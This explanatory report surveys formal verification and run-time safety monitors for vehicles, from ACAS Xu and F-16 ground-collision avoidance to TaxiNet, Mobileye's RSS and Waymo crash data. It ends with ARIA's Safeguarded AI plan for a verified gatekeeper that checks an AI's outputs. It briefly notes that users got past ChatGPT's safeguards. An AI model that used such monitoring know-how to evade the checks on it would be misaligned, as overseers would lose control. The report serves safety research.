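The 45 networks have been far more useful in research than in aircraft. They are small, public and connected to a real safety problem, and they come with a list of properties to verify, so researchers can easily compare a new tool with earlier ones in a paper. VNN-COMP, an annual contest held since 2020, tests verification tools on these networks and many others.

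In 2025 the ACAS Xu benchmark consisted of 186 checks based on the original ten properties. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that each tool had 116 seconds per check. Some of these checks took days in 2017. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates the range of values that each unit can take, layer by layer, and splits the problem into cases only if the output range is too wide to settle the question. It does much of this on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once.

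The contest had 25 benchmarks in 2025, and their networks varied enormously in size:

| Network | Parameters | Property to check |
|---|---|---|
| Controller for a small drone | 275 | The controlled drone is stable |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 per network | The ten original properties |
| Vision transformers, small versions of a modern image classifier | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label |
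| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | Same |
| VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 | 138 million | Same, for changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

These are the sizes of the networks entered, and a tool may leave many of the checks on a large network unresolved. Even the largest network is tiny compared with a frontier language model.

The property being checked matters as much as the size of the network. Checks on large networks mostly concern robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. Robustness is an open-loop property, and checking it does not require a definition of safe behaviour or a model of the outside world. The stability check on the drone controller covers a closed-loop property, but that network has only 275 parameters. The check also replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small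 neural network to make the problem easier for the tools.

Verification tools can contain bugs, so the contest takes away 150 points for a wrong answer and gives only 10 for a right one. Two of the 2025 benchmarks existed mainly to catch tools that report false statements as proved.

The organisers planned similar procedures for 2026, with results due in Lisbon in July (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). By then the tools had also begun to reach industry. Pagetti reports that business units at Airbus use DecoMon, a verification library the company developed. MathWorks, maker of the engineering software MATLAB, has included α,β-CROWN in its products since its first release of 2026. Its worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, shows customers how to verify the same 45 networks. The verification methods have therefore reached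 the third rung of the ladder, adoption in part, although the networks they were developed for are still on the first.

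## Safety monitors: DARPA's Assured Autonomy and the F-16's ground collision system

Run-time assurance lets engineers use a controller that nobody can verify, such as a large neural network or a human pilot. A simple trusted monitor checks the controller's behavior and switches to a safe backup when needed. The US Air Force has used this method on F-16 fighters since 2014 to stop pilots from flying into the ground. DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme, which began around 2018, tried it on vehicles with learned components but did not get past demonstrations.

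### How a monitor takes over

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a system with four parts. The primary controller normally flies or drives the vehicle. A monitor compares the vehicle's state with its safety limits. A backup controller can carry out a simple safe manoeuvre, such as braking, and a switching rule determines which controller is in charge. Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described this arrangement, known as the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The driverless train in the earlier example used a version in which ordinary software drove the train until the safety controller had to brake.

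Engineers need to verify only the monitor, the switching rule and the backup. If these work, the vehicle stays safe whatever the primary controller does, so engineers can retrain or replace that controller without repeating the proof. But the monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent a crash. For example, it is too late to brake when a car is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, even though the car hasn't hit anything yet.

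Suppose an aircraft is diving towards flat ground at speed v and at an angle γ below the horizontal. The backup rolls the wings level, which takes t seconds, and then pulls the aircraft up along a circular arc. It can recover only if the height h satisfies

h ≥ vt sin γ + (v²/a)(1 − cos γ),

where a is the acceleration that bends the flight path upwards. The first term is the height lost during the roll, and the second is the height lost during the pull-up.

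An aircraft diving at 45 degrees and 200 metres per second loses about 140 metres of height during a one-second roll. The wings then pull at 5g, five times the force of gravity, but gravity works against them, which leaves about 4g, or 39 metres per second squared. The pull-up takes another 300 metres, so the backup must take over at least 440 metres above the ground. At 300 metres per second, it would need about 880 metres. A rule that switched at one fixed height would therefore act too late for a fast aircraft or needlessly early for a slow one.

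Real terrain is uneven, so a monitor may simulate the backup manoeuvre instead of using a formula. Before accepting a command, it predicts where the command would put the vehicle one step later and simulates the backup from there. It allows the command only if the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state that the vehicle can safely maintain, such as standing still or flying in a circle. If the check fails, the vehicle can follow the last path that passed. Like the train's invariant, this argument applies at each step and so covers a journey of any length, as long as the simulation matches the real vehicle.

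In 2017 ASTM International, a standards organisation, published F3269, the first standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft. It used the Simplex architecture, and a 2021 revision allowed designs that adjust a dangerous command instead of replacing it. The standard also covers aircraft with several backups, which may conflict with one another. One design, EVAA, deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would, so it might enter a no-fly zone to avoid hitting the ground.

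### The F-16 system

Hard turns in a fighter can make pilots black out or lose their sense of direction. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to "controlled flight into terrain", in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g and then returns control to the pilot.

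In May 2016 a student pilot blacked out over Arizona while turning at nearly 9g. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to pull up. Auto GCAS recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked their requirements in an unexpected order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a component it relies on has failed. A faulty navigation unit could otherwise make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.
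2. Do not interfere. The system must not act during landings. Pilots can turn it off, or choose a smaller safety margin for low flying.
3. Prevent collisions. The system must act when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain plus a buffer, and stop as soon as the aircraft will clear it.

Hobbs and colleagues say this order was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably make pilots switch the system off.

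The designers therefore had to know how late the system could begin a recovery. In a 1995 study, 19 years before the system entered service, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the example above, the aircraft descends about 210 metres in that time, so the system should act between 650 and 440 metres.

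The buffer has to fit inside this narrow band. The FAA VAIL Project, which explains how to design such a system, says the buffer should allow for errors in the aircraft's measured position, the predicted path and the terrain map, and for computing delays. The F-16 system's single fixed manoeuvre makes the path easier to predict. The manoeuvre also resembles what pilots learn in training, which helped them trust it.

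### Evidence without proof

Auto GCAS was fielded on the F-16 mainly because of flight tests. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, writes that the Air Force's 416th Flight Test Squadron "tested and proved" the system, but "proved" here means that it worked in flight. Hobbs and colleagues describe the pilot study, the requirements and the checks for component failures, but no formal proof of the fielded system. Hobbs had worked on Auto GCAS, and their article has a section on formal verification, so they would probably have mentioned a major proof. Hobbs's doctoral thesis on formal specifications for such systems dates from 2020, six years after the F-16 system entered service.

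The Air Force could accept this evidence partly because a human pilot was already flying the aircraft. If Auto GCAS fails to act, the pilot is no worse off than without it. The system can reduce deaths without preventing every crash, as long as it seldom causes harm itself. A monitor meant to make an unverified neural network safe to use has a harder job, because there may be no pilot to notice what it misses.

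The Air Force began fitting the ground collision system to its F-16s in September 2014, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months. The F-35 received it in 2019. Technicians were still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026, according to *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), a photo report from the Air Force's training command.

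AFRL credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, from the F-16's maker, gives 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, probably because it is more recent. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, which would make 15 aircraft. Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the system. Popular Science reports that in two cases over Nevada, pilots who had blacked out woke during the pull-up and helped recover the aircraft, though the Air Force Safety Center still credits the system with saving their lives. AFRL also says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such ground collisions, but this is a developer's estimate, not a count of crashes.

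Engineers have since flown Guardrails, a monitor with a mathematical guarantee, on a modified F-16 (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). It blends the pilot's command with the backup's, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit, instead of switching abruptly. The guarantee relies on a theorem much like the step-by-step argument above. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, Guardrails enforced limits on altitude, position and g-force, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. However, the theorem applies to a model of the aircraft, and the flights tested Guardrails with a human pilot, not a neural network.

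### Assured Autonomy

DARPA wanted "continual assurance" for vehicles with learned components. DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022), from the Pentagon's test office, explains that engineers would give provisional assurance when they designed a vehicle, then keep checking and updating that assurance in use as the vehicle and its surroundings changed. The first phase lasted 18 months and ended shortly before January 2020, so the programme probably began in mid-2018. It was still listed as active in May 2022. Neither the test office nor DARPA's report on the first phase gives a budget.

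That report, DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), describes work in three domains:

| Domain | Teams | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Air | University of California, Berkeley; Collins Aerospace; SGT; Boeing | A small aircraft taxied around an obstacle, and stopped when something obscured its camera |
| Land | HRL Laboratories; a US Army vehicle centre | An off-road vehicle used laser sensing to tell the ground from obstacles and steer around them |
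| Underwater | Vanderbilt University; University of Pennsylvania; Northrop Grumman | An underwater vehicle inspected equipment on the seabed without a map of the area |

The HRL team made the most direct use of proof, writing computer-checked safety proofs about mathematical models of the learned components. It also added a monitor to measure how far the real vehicle departed from its model. The monitor can show when a proof may no longer apply, but it does not remove the difference between model and reality. Sandeep Neema, who managed the programme for DARPA, said that important work remained before any of the technologies would be ready for deployment.

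### TaxiNet and its failures

The aircraft team worked on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing neural network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway. It uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A simple handwritten controller steers using these two estimates.

The Berkeley researchers tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for conditions in which a system violates its specification. This method, called falsification, uses a formal specification but is closer to testing than to proof.

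*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) reports over 4,000 flight simulator runs with varied times of day, clouds, rain, and starting positions and headings. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Since some runs began up to 8 metres away, the researchers gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres, after which it had to stay there. It succeeded in only 55% of runs, and in 9% it left the runway.

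The network did badly in the dim light of early morning and where a crossing runway hid the markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons, even though the runway was bright and easy to see. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image at those times. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. They also reran the failures using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimate. Every run succeeded, so the network was responsible for all the failures.

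Retraining the network on more varied images raised the success rate to 82%. Adding images from the crossing and the start of the runway raised it to 86%, and the aircraft left the runway in only 0.5% of runs. The aircraft still tended to stray several metres at the crossing, and this network did worse on the rest of the runway than the other retrained networks. Fremont and colleagues, who included two Boeing researchers, called the 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system. They noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that Boeing did not intend to deploy.

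### Why an image is hard to specify

The requirement for the whole aircraft is a single inequality, but nobody has written an equivalent for the network. Ideally, the network would report the correct position for every image the camera might take. A formal specification of this would have to define which grids of numbers show a centreline two metres to the left, including in rain, at dusk, or with tyre marks across the paint. Such a definition would make the network largely unnecessary. Păsăreanu, Mangal and Gopinath point out in *Compositional Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* that engineers train these networks on labelled examples instead, so there are no formal requirements to verify them against.

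One way around this is to model the camera. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) replaces it with a second neural network that generates a runway image for a given position and heading. A verification tool can then analyse the two networks together and check whether the aircraft stays on the runway and moves towards its centre. The result covers only the images the generator can produce, which may not include a shadow or an unfamiliar crossing.

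Even this required simplifications. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) reports that the earlier work replaced the image generator with a smaller network that imitated it. This smaller network and the controller had seven layers in total, whereas TaxiNet has 24, according to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023). Each simplification makes the proof easier but less representative of the real camera and network.

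TaxiNet has since become a standard research example, like the ACAS Xu networks. *SAVER* (2024) tests a version whose images contain random noise. When the aircraft started 5 metres from the centreline, it had less than a 90% chance of being within 1 metre of it after taxiing 100 metres.

### Monitors around the network

Collins Aerospace, working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, added monitors to the system instead of verifying the network. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes three monitors that estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. The preferred one uses GPS, another uses conventional image processing to look for the painted line, and the third uses acceleration measurements if the other two are unavailable. Another monitor checks whether the camera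 image resembles the network's training data.

A selector chooses the most reliable estimate, and a "contingency manager" then gives one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft doesn't stop on the runway unnecessarily. To test the system, the Collins team trained a network only on morning images and ran it in the afternoon. The network steered badly, but the monitors intervened in time to keep the aircraft safe.

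The team generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications and proved them correct. It also checked the overall design with AGREE, the contract tool that Cofer and others had used in HACMS. These proofs cover how the system responds to the monitors' estimates, but not whether the estimates are right.

Cofer also asked whether engineers can build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network. On a runway they probably can, because GPS can locate the aircraft and the backup only has to stop it. But if GPS is accurate enough to check the network, it might also be accurate enough to steer the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller can do the job. The camera is most useful where other position estimates are poor, which is also where the monitors are weakest.

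The Berkeley researchers tried to train a monitor on simulations instead of writing one. In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) used 500 simulated runs to train a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that predicts when TaxiNet will fail. Their first version used the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position, and it mainly raised alarms on clear afternoons. The aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where a long stretch of skid marks covered the centreline. A second version that also used skid marks switched to a simulated human driver in time.

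Fremont and colleagues originally included a tyre mark in their tests, but removed it because its effect seemed negligible. A long stretch of marks is harder to handle than one, and the networks may have differed, but the omission shows how easily an environment model can leave out something important. Torfah and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect a fully correct monitor for such a system. They trained theirs to err towards false alarms rather than missed dangers. This improves safety but does not provide the guarantee expected of a verified monitor.

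### After the demonstrations

In the programme's second phase, the Collins team moved on to collision avoidance in the air, where the aircraft cannot stop. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a demonstration with two Boeing test aircraft, one acting as the intruder. A neural network and a conventional planner each proposed a route around the intruder. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and chose a plan that kept them far enough apart. The team also tested the monitor with a moving storm and with a deliberately defective network.

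Unlike TaxiNet, this network did not take images as input, so the team could also check it with Marabou, a successor to Reluplex. They confirmed that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. The monitor was meant to catch such faults in flight, but finding one beforehand gave the developers a chance to correct it.

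Assured Autonomy therefore reached the second rung of the ladder of outcomes, and there is no public record of a fielded vehicle that uses its monitors or proofs. Some of the work continued in ANSR, a later programme that combines neural networks with explicit reasoning. In 2023, Cofer thought engineers could make progress with small networks that take a few numerical inputs, but expected vision networks to remain difficult where safety requirements were strictest.

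Boeing is still working on automatic taxiing. In June 2025 it announced tests at a NASA site in California with a Cessna Caravan, the type of aircraft used for TaxiNet (Boeing, 2025). Its "auto taxi" system combines digital instructions from air traffic control with sensor data to steer the aircraft between the gate and the runway, while pilots watch constantly. The system is still in testing. The announcement does not mention TaxiNet, Assured Autonomy or a run-time monitor. Boeing may have reused some of what it learned, but there is no public evidence that it did.

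## Self-driving cars: a mathematical safety rule and the evidence used instead

Unlike the vehicles in Assured Autonomy, some cars that depend on neural networks now carry the public every day. By June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo justifies this with simulations, a written safety argument and crash statistics. In 2017, three researchers at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, argued that counting miles and running simulations could not establish safety, and proposed a mathematical rule instead.

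### The rule and its proof

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduces Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model meant to guarantee that a self-driving car never causes a crash. This is weaker than guaranteeing that the car is never in a crash, which is impossible because a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway cannot stop the others from driving into it. RSS formalizes five common-sense rules: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, take care where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

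The first rule requires a minimum following distance. Suppose a car travelling at speed v follows another travelling at speed u, and the front car suddenly brakes at rate c, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car takes r seconds to react and, like the driverless train in its worst cycle, may accelerate at rate a until then. It covers vr + ar²/2 while reacting and (v + ar)²/(2b) while braking, where b is the weakest braking the rule permits. The front car stops in u²/(2c). The rear car therefore stops behind the front car if the gap at the start is more than

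vr + ar²/2 + (v + ar)²/(2b) − u²/(2c),

or more than zero if this is negative.

This calculation compares only the cars' stopping positions, so the proof must also rule out an earlier collision. It assumes that b is smaller than c, which means that once the rear car is faster, it stays faster and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

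The rest of the argument resembles the invariant for the driverless train. When the gap becomes too small, the rear car has r seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that always does this never hits the car in front, as long as the front car never reverses or brakes harder than c.

### The assumed numbers decide the distance

Here is the formula for two cars that are both travelling at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour), with a = 3 metres per second squared:

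| | Slow reaction, weak brakes | Fast reaction, equal brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time r | 1 s | 0.1 s |
| Weakest rear braking b | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Strongest front braking c | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Distance covered while reacting | 31.5 m | 3.0 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 136.1 m | 57.4 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 56.3 m | 56.3 m |
| Minimum gap | 111 m | 4 m |

The same proof supports both distances, although one is 27 times the other. If the front car in the second column brakes at 9.8 metres per second squared instead of 8, its stopping distance is about ten metres shorter and the rear car can hit it.

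Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledged that a very high value of c makes the assumption safer but, in the extreme case, requires the car to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. That would make the first gap 168 metres. They argued that regulators should choose the numbers, with different values for wet or icy roads.

The main technical criticism came from a project funded by Intel, Mobileye's parent company. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) pointed out that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose r is 1 second, b is 8 and c is 4, as might happen behind a loaded lorry. At 30 metres per second the formula gives a negative number, so any gap counts as safe. The rear car actually needs a gap of nearly ten metres to avoid hitting the lorry while both are still braking. The original proof excluded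 this case by assuming that b is smaller than c, but an engineer who used only the formula could miss it. Koopman and colleagues added a condition to cover it.

They also showed that a car on ice behind one on a good surface might need a gap of more than half a kilometre, which nobody would accept on a dry summer day. Their solution was to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry roads or hills with patches of ice, and prove safety separately in each. Each proof holds only if the car correctly recognises which region it is in, and that recognition is still probabilistic.

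### Perception errors

The formula assumes the gap and both speeds are known, but a real car has to estimate them from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. If the car does not detect the vehicle in front, the rule cannot make it keep its distance. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, rear-ended a city bus in San Francisco. Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, recalls the belief that a robotaxi with all these sensors would never do this.

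Mobileye's answer was to validate sensing separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed that at least two independent systems should be able to detect every object, and estimated that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate them. If each system misses a car once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, both will miss it in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But fog or a low sun may impair several sensors at once, in which case the failures are not independent and the two rates can't simply be multiplied.

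Other researchers have tried to connect perception to the proof. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes "perception contracts", which state how large a network's errors may be before the vehicle becomes unsafe. Researchers can prove that the vehicle is safe within those bounds, but they have only a statistical guarantee that a given network stays within them. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024) describes a further difficulty for car makers, who buy components from competing suppliers that may not disclose how their software works.

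### What became of RSS

Researchers outside Mobileye worked on the mathematics. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objected that Mobileye had not written the rules in a formal logic, so nobody could derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) proved the following-distance part of the rules in KeYmaera X, the proof tool the Autoware researchers used.

RSS also influenced IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE. Jack Weast of Intel, one of Koopman's co-authors, chaired the working group. IEEE (2020) describes early plans for the standard to list reasonable assumptions about other road users, identify ways to check conformance, and define an example model. The standard appeared in 2022, and IEEE's current summary mentions only the assumptions and the situations in which developers must consider them. One such assumption is how hard the car in front might brake.

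Companies therefore agreed on which numbers a safety model needs, but not on a formula or values. A companion IEEE document (2024) gives guidance on choosing the values, but the IEEE working group warns that following it "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system". RSS has reached the fourth rung of the ladder of outcomes only in this limited sense, since the summary does not mention proof.

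The evidence of RSS in use is older. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that it was running in Mobileye's test fleet, which puts it on the second rung. Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) addressed the concern that RSS would slow traffic and proposed a version that would brake early to protect human drivers. Mobileye may since have put some form of the rule into cars on sale, but that would not show that a whole car, including its perception, satisfies the theorem.

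### How robotaxis reached the road

Waymo relied on several kinds of evidence before it had many driverless miles. In one study, it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had objected that a simulator accurate for one version of the software can be wrong for the next, because the new version may confuse human drivers by behaving oddly, in ways the simulator does not model.

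Waymo combines its evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Underwriters Laboratories, an American safety organisation, published a standard called UL 4600 in 2020. The standard, written mainly by Koopman, lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. It does not set a pass mark or require formal verification, so a company can follow it without proving anything mathematically.

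In the United States, the company largely decides whether its own safety case is good enough. Koopman told Congress in *Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) that existing regulations put no meaningful limits on companies developing fully autonomous vehicles. In *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), he called the question of who decides, and on what data, the most important ethical issue in deployment.

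Waymo also limited early risk by expanding in stages. It opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Its driverless cars covered 74,000 miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Waymo (2023) reported that its first million driverless miles included two collisions of the kind that people normally report to the police.

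### How many miles are enough?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human fatality rate at one per million hours of driving, or one per 30 million miles at 30 miles per hour. Driving 30 million miles without a death does not show that a robotaxi matches this rate, because a car with exactly the human rate would have about a 37% chance of doing the same.

If fatal crashes occur at a rate of p per mile, the chance of having none in m miles is about e^(−pm), which falls below 5% when pm reaches 3. To be 95% confident that its cars have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, a company therefore needs to drive them about three times the average distance between human fatal crashes without one. On Mobileye's figures, this is 90 million miles. In the cities where Waymo operated from 2021 to 2024, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles outside motorways,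 so the required distance there is about 136 million miles. A single fatal crash, even one that the robotaxi did not cause, would raise this to about 215 million.

Mobileye's researchers thought society would demand cars a thousand times safer than human drivers, which would take at least 30 billion miles of driving to show. They added that any change to the planning software would restart the count. But regulators never imposed that target on robotaxis, and measuring the rate of less serious crashes takes far fewer miles. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles.

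### The crash record

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the latest independent study of Waymo's crash rate, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas and years, excluding motorways. During those years, companies had to report even tiny bumps to the federal government, while people often failed to report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read every report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police.

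| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involved a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

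Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. There were only three crashes with cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse at avoiding them. Waymo's newer data largely settle that question. It had nine crashes that injured cyclists, where average human drivers would have had about 65.

Those data cover all 271.3 million miles. Waymo compares them with police records from the same areas, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most. Its cars had about 183 crashes that injured someone, compared with about 1,024 expected for human drivers. Three of Waymo's crashes caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. The 95% intervals, which account for chance in Waymo's counts, are reductions of about 79–85% for crashes causing any injury and 85–99% for those causing serious injury or death.

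These comparisons have weaknesses. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that Waymo is as safe as a careful driver. IIHS had to judge which crashes people would have reported, and it relied on Waymo for the mileage. Other companies publish few or no mileage figures, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

Empty robotaxis also have no passengers to injure. Jang (2026) estimated in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that this accounts for about 42% of the difference between driverless cars and human drivers in the share of crashes that caused injuries. Empty cars probably do not explain most of Waymo's lower crash rate, because crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside.

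### Are statistics enough?

For injury crashes in the cities where Waymo operates, the statistics now seem sufficient. These crashes are frequent enough to count, the reduction is large, and IIHS found a similar pattern with a different method. Waymo's cars also did well on RSS's first rule, hitting other vehicles from behind about a tenth as often as human drivers did. Jang, who included other companies, found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times for every time they struck another vehicle.

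The evidence for fatal crashes is weaker. Human drivers would have only about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, and the company says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result. The injury figures may not be a reliable substitute. In *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (2025), Waymo researchers Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues found that a larger share of fatal crashes involve pedestrians, cyclists, single vehicles or oncoming traffic, and warned that good results in minor crashes may not predict results in severe ones.

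Companies can also collect crash statistics only after exposing the public to the risk. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. Both companies' programmes later shut down. The statistics also describe past software. Waymo combines the miles from all its releases because each release has too few to analyse separately, so its record is evidence that its release process works, but not a direct measurement of the next version's safety.

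The main advantage of a proof over crash statistics is that it can come before the cars put anyone at risk, but RSS would not have removed the need for real driving. Engineers still have to learn on real roads how often the sensors fail and how hard other cars brake. A proof that a car never causes a collision also would not have covered the worst thing the Cruise robotaxi did, which was to drag a pedestrian, because that happened after a first impact that another driver caused.

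## Safeguarded AI: the British programme for guarantees about AI

Mobileye's researchers wanted to prove that one kind of machine was safe before it put anyone at risk. In February 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, published a plan to obtain mathematical guarantees for AI more generally. The aim of its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, was to show that advanced AI could run physical systems such as electricity grids within proven limits. By mid-2026 ARIA had cancelled the parts of the programme that would have built and deployed such systems, and was offering to fund verified security software instead.

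### World model, specification and verifier

The plan uses an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, described with 16 co-authors. They include Sanjit Seshia, who had set out the difficulties of verifying AI in 2016, and Clark Barrett, one of the developers of Reluplex. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, require three components:

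- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain. It does the job of the environment model in other proofs.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier establishes how far the AI meets the specification in the world model, and issues a certificate that other people can check.

Guaranteed safe AI is more ambitious than earlier verification projects because the world model may have to cover drivers, patients or a whole economy. The guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a yes or no.

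Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each component by how much safety they would provide. The table gives three versions from each ranking.

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator learned from data, which nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
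| Safety specification | People's intuitive judgements | Handwritten rules for a few properties | Everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | An automated search for failures that shows how much it has not yet covered | A proof short enough for people to read |

A system can mix levels, with an exact model of its sensors and a less exact one of the people around it. For a strong guarantee, the verifier must at least show how much it has not covered. But the definition of guaranteed safe AI is looser than the name suggests, because it also accepts an estimate of the risk that becomes exact only with unlimited computing power.

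The main argument for the approach is that tests cannot cover everything people will do with an AI system. Experts evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. To the objection that the world is too complicated to model, Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include uncertainty. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model just makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, though they are no more likely to be true.

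### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, combines these components in a "gatekeeper", a verified check that an AI's output must pass before it takes effect. Frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, do much of the work of building it:

1. Models of roughly human ability help experts write the world model and the specification, and people audit every change.
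2. Other models search for a proof that the AI system meets the specification.
3. A training process turns a powerful model into a controller that is easier to verify.

A small, formally verified program then checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. People still have to trust the world model and the specification, so Dalrymple wanted a language for writing them that experts could read and computers could reason about.

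One specification in the thesis requires that the AI have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Without the comparison to doing nothing, the AI would also be responsible for accidents it had no part in.

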